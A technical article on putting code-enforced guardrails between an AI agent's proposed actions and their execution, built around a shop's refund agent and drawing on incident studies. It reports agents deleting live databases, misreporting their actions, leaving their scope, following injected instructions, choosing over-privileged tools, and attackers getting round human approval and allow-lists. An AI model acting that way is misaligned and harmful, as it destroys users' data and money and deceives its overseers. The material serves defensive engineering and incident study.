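# Deterministic guardrails for AI agents: separating what the model proposes from what the system executes

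## Why a model's output should not be executed as a command

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses which software tools to call and acts on the results. The model itself only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions such as querying a database, changing a file or making a payment. A guardrail is any check or limit on what an agent may read, say or do. A deterministic guardrail is one that code enforces, so the same proposed action in the same circumstances always gets the same result. The model can make different choices in the same circumstances, and this inconsistency can do more harm in a program that moves money than in a chatbot.

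Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle 1,000 refund requests a day, with an average refund of $40. The agent has tools to look up orders, issue refunds and send emails. When a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, the agent should find the order, work out whether the shop owes a refund, issue it if so, and tell the customer.

### Where text becomes an action

The shop's engineers first describe each tool to the model, giving its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes. The agent then runs in a loop, which Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, divides into five steps. The application sends the model the customer's message and the tool descriptions. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, such as the refund function with an order number and an amount. The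 application runs the function. It then sends the result back with the conversation so far, and the cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call. One complete attempt at a task is called a run. OpenAI's *function calling* guide describes the same arrangement, in which the shop's own code executes the call.

"The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic puts it. (For a few tools, web search among them, the code runs on Anthropic's servers and not the customer's, but it is still code that runs it.) So there is always a moment when a string of characters has arrived and nothing has happened yet. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents vary, write the loop as a chain:

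state → model output → parsed action → observation → new state

An error in a model's output has no effect until the harness acts on it. If the model writes "400" instead of "40" and the harness runs whatever it parses, the system issues a $400 refund instead of a $40 one. According to *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026), many current systems pass the model's output to the execution layer with little or nothing in between. Agents have already deleted live data on the coding platform Replit and at the company PocketOS.

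### Why the same request can lead to different actions

The best-known reason a model's output varies between runs is sampling. At each step the model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score z. The software then draws a token at random, with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called temperature. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example of a refund dispute with four possible next moves: look up the order, escalate, ask a question, or deny the request. With scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 and a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%, so more than a third of runs would start with something other than the lookup. At a temperature of 0.5, the lookup's share rises to 87%. The model computes each token from the text so far, including the tokens already drawn, so one early difference can change the rest of the run.

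Setting the temperature to zero makes a hosted model's output more repeatable, because the software then always takes the top-scoring token, but the output can still vary. Servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. A different batch size can change the order in which the computer adds numbers. The order matters because computers round as they add. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. These rounding differences can slightly change the tokens' scores and occasionally change which token scores highest.

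For the 2025 article *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers at Thinking Machines sent an open model the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers swapped in routines whose results do not depend on the batch, all 1,000 texts matched. Those routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate test on a smaller model. The problem remained in November 2026, when *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* described the same dependence on the batch.

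*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the rounding noise hardly affects tokens whose probability is near 0 or 1 and matters most for those between 0.2 and 0.8. If the same holds for the shop, clear-cut refund requests would get the same result nearly every time, but other people's traffic on the server could change the outcome of disputed ones, where a person would also hesitate.

Small changes in wording are a separate source of variation. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, built pairs of coding requests that differ in one verb. With "write" the model called a tool, and with "discuss" it answered in text. The effect appeared in seven open models, though the researchers kept only pairs that showed it, and "discuss" does ask for something different. A different request can't explain the result in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model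 Comparisons* (2026), where the user's task stayed the same and only the tool's description changed. On one set of tasks, the small open model Phi-4 called the tool in 45%, 92% or 77% of episodes, depending on which of three descriptions it had. An engineer who edits the refund tool's description may therefore also change how often the shop issues refunds.

An agent's actions can vary even when its task and tтools stay the same. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times each on 19 tasks, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same call. On a scale where 1 means identical, the order of tool calls scored 0.87 across repeated runs and the arguments only 0.69. In 60% of the cases where runs diverged, they did so in the first two steps. Differences in arguments did little harm in that experiment because they were mostly things like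 a differently phrased search query. But a refund amount is also an argument, and no variation in it is acceptable.

Success also varies between runs of the same task. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent using Anthropic's Sonnet model passed 24 tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 12 of them all five times. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 11.5% of the coding tasks flipped between pass and fail from one run to the next, even at temperature zero. Each run was a whole coding session, so the environment rather than the model may have caused some of the flips.

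The newest models can be much more consistent. *cua-speedrun* (2026) covers five runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 desktop-computer tasks. The model got full credit all five times on 42 tasks, four times on two tasks, and never on the remaining six. A consistent model can still be wrong. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) studied 8,000 runs of four models on research questions and found that 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors fell on questions where it took nearly the same route each time. (Some of these were correct answers that the scoring missed, but most of the ones Mehta checked were real mistakes.) A model's output therefore needs checking even when it isn't random, because a perfectly repeatable model that misreads a certain kind of order would misread it every time.

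### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability p, and a single failure ruins the run. Then a run of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 10-step run succeeds 90% of the time, a 50-step run 61% and a 100-step run 37%. Each step would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time for a 50-step run to succeed 90% of the time. The refund agent makes only three tool calls per run, but at 99% per call its runs still succeed only 97% of the time, so about 30 of every 1,000 daily requests would fail.

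This calculation is common in arguments about agents, but it assumes that errors are independent and that agents never recover from them. Neither is true in general. In Mehta's runs, an early wrong action tended to commit the agent to a wrong path. When errors cluster like this, more runs are error-free than the formula predicts for the same average error rate, but the bad runs are worse. Agents can also recover from some errors, for instance by retrying a lookup after the database returns "no such order", but retrying can't undo a sent email.

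An agent's success rate could also be lower than 61%. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's accuracy tends to fall as the record of earlier steps grows, so step 50 may well be less reliable than step 1. The 61% is best read as an illustration of why a per-step rate that sounds excellent may not be good enough, not as a forecast for any actual agent.

Clustered errors also weaken the popular fix of running the agent several times and taking the majority answer. In earlier work on single-answer reasoning problems, voting raised accuracy by 5 to 17 percentage points. In Mehta's multi-step runs, a vote among three raised it by at most 2 points, because the runs often made the same mistake.

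### Steps that must be exact and steps that need judgement

Not every step needs a model. Qi and colleagues separate work that must be done exactly as specified (looping, branching, keeping steps in order) from work where the right output is open to interpretation, such as understanding a message or writing a summary. Their example is a task that fetches eight web pages, summarises each and writes a report. A model controlling the loop may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early. Three lines of code visit all eight pages every time, and the model can still write the summaries. Qi and colleagues make an exception for exploratory work with no known structure, where a model may have to direct itself.

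In the refund agent, interpreting the customer's message takes judgement, because "It came in pieces" might describe a broken lamp or a flat-pack shelf. But the system can look up exactly whether the order exists, belongs to this customer and is still inside the returns window, and how much of the payment remains unrefunded, so there is no benefit in having a model estimate these facts.

### What each kind of guardrail can guarantee

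Suppose the shop wants to be certain that no refund exceeds what the customer paid. It could write that rule into the prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every request. This is easy and usually works. But an instruction only makes some outputs more likely than others, so it can't guarantee that the model will follow the rule, and it becomes less reliable alongside other instructions. Qi and colleagues describe agents with twenty or more written rules, where the model follows some and has dropped others by the fifth step.

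The shop could instead have a second model review each refund. This model can catch problems that no simple rule covers, such as a rude reply or a refund that makes no sense given the complaint. But its verdict is still a model's output. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* lists model-as-judge systems among those that wrongly assume repeatable results, and a message that misleads the first model may also mislead the reviewer. A team can measure how many bad refunds the reviewer catches, but it can't guarantee that the reviewer will catch the next one.

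The shop could instead use code to refuse any refund greater than the payment minus earlier refunds. This guarantees that no refund above the limit passes the check, whatever the model wrote or the customer's message contained. A developer who built an automated trading system, writing for O'Reilly, describes an agent that mistakes the decimal point in 15.500 units of a cryptocurrency (fifteen and a half) for a thousands separator, reads the figure as 15,500 and proposes an order worth about $40 million. A check with a fixed limit of $50,000 per order blocks it without having to interpret the decimal separator.

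A deterministic check guarantees only that the system follows the rule as written, and the rule can be wrong. If the shop's programmer forgets to subtract earlier refunds, the check will always approve a second $40 refund for the same lamp.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, traced commands from the model to the program that received them. All ten harnesses they measured altered some correct calls on the way, for example by stripping quotation marks. In a collection of 47,828 commands from real work on Windows machines, the command-line tool in Anthropic's Claude Code changed 12% of those that carried code, escape sequences or long text. When it changed backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error about 81% of the time. Reviews based on the agent's own logs attributed 95% of the failures to the model, although the path between model and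 program had caused more than half.

An advantage of code is that the same input produces the same mistake each time. An engineer can reproduce the double refund on the first try, fix the rule and add a test to catch the error if it returns.

### Letting the model propose and code execute

The system should therefore treat every model output as a proposal, and code should decide whether to execute it. He and Yu call this the Decoupling Principle: a reasoning model should produce an intent that software can verify, and should have no direct power to act on it. The O'Reilly piece compares the agent to an untrusted user filling in a form. In the shop, "refund $40 on this order" becomes an entry on such a form. Code looks up the order, applies the rules (a policy check), and only then contacts the payment provider, using credentials the model cannot access.

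Operating systems have separated requesting an action from executing it for decades. An ordinary program runs in user space, where it can perform any computation but cannot directly write to the disk or open a network connection. To do either, it must send a request to the kernel, the privileged core of the system, which checks the request before carrying it out. People can install a word processor without first proving that it is free of bugs, because the kernel limits what those bugs can affect.

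The arrangement depends on assumptions that He and Yu state formally. One is that every change to the system passes through the checking layer. If the refund agent can also run arbitrary commands on a server that stores the payment password, the check on the refund tool protects very little. Another is that the check has all the information it needs. A rule that reads yesterday's copy of the order database can approve a refund that the shop already paid this morning.

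The extra layer adds delay and forces engineers to define each action precisely, which is not worthwhile for simple summarising, according to the O'Reilly piece. The delay can be small, though. In a prototype that manages cloud servers, He and Yu measured a median of 12.4 milliseconds.

A kernel checks whether a program is allowed to delete a file, not whether deleting it is a good idea. Similarly, the shop's code can confirm that a customer paid $40 for a lamp and has had no refund, but it cannot verify whether the lamp was broken.

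## Listing the ways the agent can fail

The shop's code can refuse a refund above the customer's payment only because someone anticipated that failure. A team therefore needs to list possible failures before it writes any checks. Safety engineers have long had methods for this. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works forward from the parts of a system to the harm each could do, while System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) works back from losses to the actions that would cause them.

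### Scoring failures one by one

FMEA is common in aerospace, car making and medical devices. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) sets out the usual procedure. The team starts with the functions the system must perform and writes down the ways each could fail, with their causes and effects. It then scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, on severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect. Multiplying these scores gives the risk priority number, and the team deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

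Take the function "issue the refund". Suppose the payment provider pays the customer $40, but its reply gets lost. The agent sees no confirmation and sends the refund again. The shop might give this a 6 for severity, a 5 for likelihood because timeouts are fairly common, and a 7 for detection because a customer who received $80 may not complain. The product is 210. A refund on the wrong order is more serious (8) but rarer (2), and someone soon writes in about it (3), so its product is only 48. With a few more rows, all with invented scores, the table might look like this:

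| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product | What the shop builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second refund after a timeout | 6 | 5 | 7 | 210 | Test: drop the provider's reply and count the payments |
| Large refund on a false claim | 7 | 3 | 6 | 126 | Approval rule: a person approves refunds above $200 |
| Email promises a refund that never went out | 4 | 4 | 5 | 80 | Test: make the refund call fail and read the email |
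| Refund on the wrong order | 8 | 2 | 3 | 48 | Limit: the tool accepts only this customer's orders |
| Email reveals another customer's address | 9 | 1 | 4 | 36 | Limit: the agent can read only this customer's records |

The purpose of the exercise is to fill the last column with things an engineer can build, and an entry like "be careful with timeouts" is too vague for that.

The ranking can be misleading. Leaking an address is the most severe failure in the table, yet it ranks last. The scores only put failures in order. An 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying scores has no clear meaning. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), a risk assessment for radiotherapy, describes its likelihood and detection scales as highly non-linear but keeps the multiplication for consistency and convenience.

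Whether we multiply or add the scores can change the order of the failures. If each extra point stood for a tenfold increase, we should add them, because 10ᵃ × 10ᵇ × 10ᶜ = 10ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁺ᶜ. The address leak would then rank above the broken promise, with 14 points against 13, although multiplying gives the leak 36 and the promise 80.

One remedy is to use severity alone to decide who reviews a failure. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) sort an agent's failures into four levels. A catastrophic failure stops automated processing, a critical one needs human review before anyone relies on the result, a marginal one goes into periodic sampling, and software handles a negligible one. In 220 runs of an early-stage auditing agent on synthetic documents, this sent 243 findings to people and more than 10,000 to automated tracking. This saves reviewers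 a lot of time, but it doesn't show that the right findings reached them. The monitors could not tell documents with planted errors from clean ones, because faults in how the agent's parts fitted together hid the difference.

A language model can quickly draft an FMEA table and may suggest failures the team has missed. However, its scores tend to be inconsistent, and *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) concludes that people need to check them.

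### Working back from the losses

The double refund fits awkwardly into FMEA, which concentrates on individual components and functions, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes. No component failed in this case. The agent retried a request that seemed to have failed, and the provider paid every refund request it received. The double refund got into the table only because someone happened to think about timeouts.

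*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes real accidents of this kind. The Mars Polar Lander's software used sensors to detect when the legs touched the ground. Unfolding the legs produced false signals, as engineers could have expected, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. On a ferry in Washington state, rental cars had an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The ferry's movement triggered the devices, and the cars could not drive off.

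STPA is meant to catch such cases. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) describes four steps. First, the team defines the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. Second, it draws the control structure, which shows who or what commands each part and what feedback comes back. Third, it identifies unsafe control actions, and fourth, it works out how each could occur. For the lander, *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) identifies the unsafe action as disabling the thrusters in the air, and the cause as the computer wrongly registering that it was on the ground.

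The agent that refunds twice also acts on a false belief. For the shop, the analysis runs as follows:

- Loss: the shop pays money it does not owe.
- Hazard: a refund has gone through, but the agent has no record of it.
- Unsafe action: the agent sends a refund while the result of an earlier attempt is unknown.
- Scenario: the provider pays, and its reply gets lost.
- Constraint: the system must not send a refund until it knows the result of every earlier attempt on that order.

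Besides timeouts, the constraint would also apply if the harness crashed after the payment, or if two copies of the agent handled the same customer's email.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong et al., 2026) adapts STPA to agents built on language models. Its example is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and discloses the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues, even though every tool works and nobody has attacked the agent.

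Their version begins with the people affected, in this case the user and the other people at the meeting. The team writes down what each of them values and counts a failure to protect it as a loss. The user values privacy and the others value prompt notice, so the losses are a leak and a late update. The team then looks for behaviour that could cause each loss, decides which losses matter enough to prevent, and writes requirements. The two requirements for the calendar agent are that its emails must contain only essential details and that it must promptly tell everyone attending about any change.

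According to Leveson and Thomas, STPA found everything that older methods found in every comparison, and more, and cost much less. But they are promoting their own method, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), a paper on automating STPA, treats the method's cost as the main obstacle to wider use. The refund agent has only three tools, so the shop could reasonably do both analyses.

### Turning requirements into rules

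Code cannot check whether an email contains "only essential details", so Doshi and colleagues rewrite each requirement in terms that software can test. All details of an event are private from people who are not attending it, and no email may contain data that is private from its recipient. Each change to an event must be followed directly by one email to every person attending.

The rules then fall into four kinds: actions the code always blocks, actions it requires, actions it allows without asking, and actions that need the user's confirmation. The shop could block any refund above the unrefunded part of the payment, require one email after every refund, allow refunds of up to $200 inside the returns window, and ask a person about larger ones. Doshi and colleagues modelled the calendar agent in Alloy, a program that searches every sequence of steps up to a set length, and it quickly found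 leaks. With the rules in place it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. They tested a mathematical model rather than a running agent, and the result depends on someone labelling private data correctly.

Many policies are hard to enforce this way. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) separates rules that software can verify, such as never sending money to a particular account, from rules that need interpretation, such as never sending money to people the user dislikes. The researchers wrote checks for permissions, scope, payments, data recipients and the number or total of actions, and ran them on recorded runs from three benchmarks. The checks caught at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any. Many of the missed violations depended on facts that appeared only in conversation. When the researchers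 changed the harness to record such facts as structured data, the share rose to 79.8%. The shop could likewise have customers tick "arrived broken" on a form, so that code could at least check that the customer had made the claim.

### What the published lists cover

Several organisations have published lists that a team can compare with its own. Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (April 2025) grew out of an FMEA by the company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. The taxonomy covers safety and security failures, including memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants information that the agent stores and later acts on.

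OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of web vulnerabilities, focuses on security. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists ten risks, including hijacked goals, misused tools, abused credentials and rogue agents, and cites a publicised incident or exploit for most of them.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a taxonomy of failures in teams of agents, derived from runs of seven popular frameworks. Its 14 failure modes have little to do with attackers and fall into three groups: flaws in the system's design, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of results.

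The entries closest to the double refund are probably "step repetition" in MAST and "tool misuse" in OWASP's list, but neither heading alone would lead anyone to think of a lost reply from a payment provider. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) recommends asking, for each category, whether it can occur in the team's own system, under what conditions, and which control would detect or prevent it. The lists are more useful as prompts for that discussion than as substitutes for the shop's table.

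The failures on a list also depend on the systems studied. MAST came from agents that share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that each keep private information, and finds failures that are not in MAST, such as an agent never discovering that another agent has the ability it needs. Its taxonomy omits MAST's step repetition, because that failure presupposes a shared process.

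### Checking the explanations of real incidents

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted SaaStr's live database during a code freeze, although the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. The agent also misreported what it had done. Sotiropoulos and colleagues classify the case under rogue agents, alongside misalignment and concealment. That classification suggests fixing the model, but the incident report attributes the deletion to the agent's development work sharing a database with the live site, which suggests using separate databases.

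*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, November 2026) tested that explanation and many others in a project called ROGUE-AI. Agents built on several companies' models searched for incidents and compared each report with the most detailed source they could open. They found 253 incidents, first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Seventy-six records needed a correction, seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. One of those two was a widely reported story that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

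The researchers kept 199 incidents in which an action the agent chose caused the harm. They gave each a single root cause, the one closest to the agent's decision:

| Root cause | What the agent did | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | Followed text in a web page, email or other outside source | 82 |
| Unchecked authority | Took a high-impact action that a human process would confirm or limit | 27 |
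| Goal overreach | Left its scope, for example by escaping a test environment | 27 |
| Wrong target | Acted on the wrong database, path, recipient or amount | 25 |
| Untrusted component | Used a tool or package that was malicious or had changed after approval | 21 |
| Instruction disregard | Broke an explicit rule from its user or owner | 8 |
| Fabrication | Stated something false that someone relied on | 6 |
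| Failure escalation | Did the damage while recovering from an error | 2 |
| Manipulation | Gave in to persuasion or pressure in conversation | 1 |

The double refund would count as failure escalation, which has only two entries. The low count does not mean such failures are rare in practice, because few shops publicise double refunds.

Untrusted instructions rank first in the table mainly because researchers like to demonstrate them. They staged 89 attacks on commercial products, and 76 were prompt injections, in which the agent follows instructions hidden in the data it reads. Only two of the 72 incidents that did real harm were prompt injections, and 62 had no attacker. In those 62, the agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its task, as when a coding agent destroyed the production systems of the course provider DataTalks.Club.

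The share of failures without an attacker depends on what one counts. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events, including 92 safety failures without an adversary, 87 of which did real harm. Of the 81 harmful cases in which a generative AI agent acted, 34 had no adversary and 44 came from attacks. The share without an attacker is much larger in ROGUE-AI, which groups attack campaigns separately and leaves out agents with malicious owners. Neither catalogue can show how often agents fail, since nobody knows how many uneventful runs there were. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. Both catalogues do support the narrower conclusion that a list of attacks alone would miss a good deal of real harm.

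### Rebuilding the incidents

A report can be right that an agent deleted a database and wrong about why. ROGUE-AI therefore treats each explanation as a hypothesis and tests it with a controlled experiment. Builder agents recreate the incident offline with invented data. They also make a matched control, which is meant to differ only in lacking the hazard that the report blames. The estimated effect of the hazard is

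effect = P(harm | hazard present) − P(harm | hazard removed).

In the Replit replication, the agent has to fix a bug in a demonstration app during a code freeze. The app's tests rebuild a table in the live site's database, so an agent that runs them to check its fix wipes 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Ordinary code inspects the final state of the database to determine whether harm occurred, because agents often misdescribe their own actions.

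Wang and colleagues built 108 such replications of 96 incidents and ran five models on them, usually three times in each condition. The models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of control runs. Every replication is based on a situation that has already gone wrong once, so these rates don't measure how often agents fail in everyday work. The gap between the conditions is still strong evidence that the hazards matter, even though some of the controls were imperfect.

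The five models reproduced the harm at least once in 57 of the 108 replications. The study's figure of 89% includes replications that worked only with older or weaker models, or after the researchers' agents had corrected them. In the Replit case, models wiped the live records in about half of the incident runs and in none of the 15 controls, which supports the shared-database explanation. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna wiped nothing in 60 further attempts, and two commercial coding agents stopped to ask permission because of the freeze.

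Across the whole set, differences between replications accounted for 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between models accounted for only 2%. For these five models, the agent's access affected harm far more than the choice of model did.

The researchers also tried to find out why agents took the harmful step. They reran the replications that each model failed most often, where harm occurred in 85% to 98% of runs, and changed one thing at a time. Repeating the user's rule left harm at 67% to 80%. Adding a note after each tool's output that stated both the hazard and its consequence, such as "the tests drop the production database", cut harm to one run in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the others. An irrelevant note of the same length had almost no effect. However, someone has to know about the hazard to write the warning, and a warning can't block an action. Two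 models often took the harmful step even when the note described the hazard.

### Which defences held

About half of the replications also ran with defences that came from the incident reports or the vendors' fixes. Where they could, the researchers then tried a variant that went after the same weakness in a different form. The totals below combine all five models:

| Defence | Harmful runs | Harmful runs with the changed form |
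|---|---|---|
| Instructions, labels or a monitoring model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tool calls, such as allowed lists, narrow credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

Deterministic checks did well against the failure they were written to prevent and much worse against a closely related one. One check blocked the pages that a website asks automated programs not to visit. When the researchers moved the data to a page that wasn't on the site's list, GPT-5.6-luna fetched it every time. Similarly, a cap on refunds would not stop an agent from issuing $400 in store credit instead.

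Whether a check works can depend on what it examines. In one replication, a third-party tool's description changed after the user had approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 runs when approval was tied to the tool's name, but in none of 16 when it was tied to a hash of the description, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does.

The perfect score for confirmation probably overstates how well it would work with real users, because the simulated user approved only what the task called for and never got tired. Microsoft's red team spent a year attacking deployed agents and found that getting around human approval was the failure it could exploit most consistently, partly by wearing people down with requests. Confirmation can also stop useful work. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with confirmation and 94 of 234 (40%) without any defence, although the other four models finished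 a larger share with confirmation.

Most of these models had become fairly good at resisting prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in none of 138 runs with untrusted instructions, but in 26% of runs without an attacker. All five models caused harm more often without an attacker than with injected text. Harm was most common, at 49% to 73% of runs, when an attacker supplied a malicious tool that the user had installed.

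### Keeping the list current

Microsoft revised its taxonomy after about a year, adding seven categories. The red team's work had confirmed some of the original predictions, contradicted others and revealed failures nobody had anticipated. In one new category, an attacker plants information early in the session to skew the agent's later decisions, although no single step looks suspicious. In another, hidden text on a screen misleads an agent that works by viewing the screen.

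Incident records can also reveal gaps in a team's tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for prompt injection. The cases covered three of the registry's twelve kinds of system, and all of them involved an attacker, so an agent could pass every one and still make a mistake that involves no attacker, such as paying the same refund twice.

A new model can bring back old failures or remove them, so *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls for retesting any agent after an update. Replications make retesting cheap, since running the ROGUE-AI set on one model costs between $0.54 and $47, depending on the model's price. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of runs on the 63 replications it could complete, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models. It also avoided five mistakes that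 at least four of those models had repeated.

Public reports usually leave out the earlier conversation, the system prompt and the tool results that led up to the harmful step. This is the main reason 12 of the replications never reproduced the reported harm. The shop has these records for its own incidents. If a customer receives $80 for a $40 lamp, an engineer can save the messages and tool replies, rebuild the case with and without the lost reply, and run both versions whenever the model, the prompt or a tool changes.

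This list is manageable because the refund agent does one job with three tools. Doshi and colleagues also chose a narrow agent, because the safety requirements of a general-purpose one are hard to specify. The shop's table will still omit something, and the damage from an unlisted failure depends on how much the agent can do.

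## Limiting the damage a single run can do

The shop can't write a specific check for a failure that is missing from its table, but it can limit in advance how much money and data any mistake could affect. A run's blast radius is the most damage it can do before something stops it. Narrow credentials, separate environments, read-only access, sandboxes and caps reduce it, and they apply whatever the model decides.

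### Narrow, short-lived credentials

A credential is a password, key or token that a program presents to show what it may do. Under the principle of least privilege, each program gets only the permissions its task needs. In the shop, the lookup tool's credential should only allow it to read orders. The refund tool's credential should allow it to send money only back to the card used for the payment.

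Most credentials allow far more than a single run needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site that stores software projects in repositories. With GitHub's older type of token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository its user can reach. Summarising one repository's open issues takes two read-only tools. In one reported attack, instructions planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token that could read only that public repository would have prevented this.

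An expiry time reduces the harm a leaked or forgotten credential can do. If the shop issues a refund credential at the start of each run and sets it to expire after 15 minutes, a copy left in a log file is useless the next day.

A credential can fail to limit an agent if it allows more than its name suggests or if the agent can also reach a broader one. Neither problem is visible while the agent behaves well. The first sign is usually an entry in the payment provider's or database's access log showing that a refund credential was used for another kind of request. The shop can find excess permissions sooner by trying the refund credential on a request it should not allow and checking that the provider refuses.

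Not every model can be trusted to choose a low-privilege tool when it also has high-privilege ones. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools, any one of which was enough to complete it. Six of the models used a high-privilege tool in more than 30% of tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%.

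Temporary errors, such as a dropped connection, made the models more likely to escalate. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool first in only 5 tasks, but it switched to one after trying one low-privilege tool in 13 tasks and after trying two in 35. A timeout at the payment provider could therefore push the refund agent towards a more powerful tool, if it had one. As *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) points out, enforcing permissions outside the model doesn't improve the model's choices. However, the limit on what the agent can do no longer depends on those choices.

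### Separate environments, read-only access and sandboxes

Engineers usually keep production, the environment that serves real customers, separate from the test and staging environments where they try out changes. If an agent works in staging with staging's own data and credentials, the worst it can do is destroy test data.

This separation fails when something connects the two sides, as a shared database did at Replit. In September 2026 a developer reported, in a post since deleted, that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. The developer had told the agent to change only a test copy. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, attributes the loss to a directory junction, a Windows feature that redirects one folder to another. An agent can also confuse the two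 environments. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault"), describes an agent that mistook a production database for a test one, after which backups restored only part of the data.

Teams often discover such failures only after losing real data. A team can check for hidden connections between staging and production beforehand by writing a harmless marked record in staging and checking that it never appears in production.

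Read-only access suits any task that only needs information. An agent with a read-only credential can't delete anything if it misunderstands a request, but it can still disclose what it reads if it can send messages. A leak doesn't change the database, so the evidence is in the outgoing messages or an unusually large number of records read. Parkinson and colleagues cite a rule that no session should combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change things or communicate with the outside. The refund agent needs all three. The shop can make its order lookups read-only, but it needs other limits for refunds and emails.

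A sandbox is an isolated environment where a program can reach only certain files and network addresses. Sandboxes matter most for agents that can run arbitrary commands, because nobody can list everything a command might do. The refund agent doesn't need to run commands, and its network rules could allow only the order database, the payment provider and the email service.

A sandbox can have holes, such as a folder that links to files outside or an allowed address that accepts dangerous requests. For example, an agent that manages servers has to reach the hosting company's interface, which may allow it to delete servers as well as restart them. Actions that get through a hole don't appear in the sandbox's log as refused attempts, so the team has to compare the files and systems outside the sandbox before and after a run.

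### Caps and the largest possible loss

A refund agent with exactly the right permissions can still issue wrong refunds. Suppose the shop's code refuses any refund above $200 unless a person approves it, and allows at most five refunds a minute. If a fault makes every refund wrong, then

loss before detection ≤ cap per action × actions per minute × minutes to detection.

If the shop needs an hour to notice the fault and stop the agent, the bound is $200 × 5 × 60 = $60,000.

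A cap on total refunds greatly lowers the worst-case loss. The shop normally refunds 1,000 × $40 = $40,000 a day, or about $1,670 an hour. If code also refuses to pay out more than $4,000 in any hour, the worst hour costs $4,000 instead of $60,000. The cap is still more than twice the average hourly volume of legitimate refunds.

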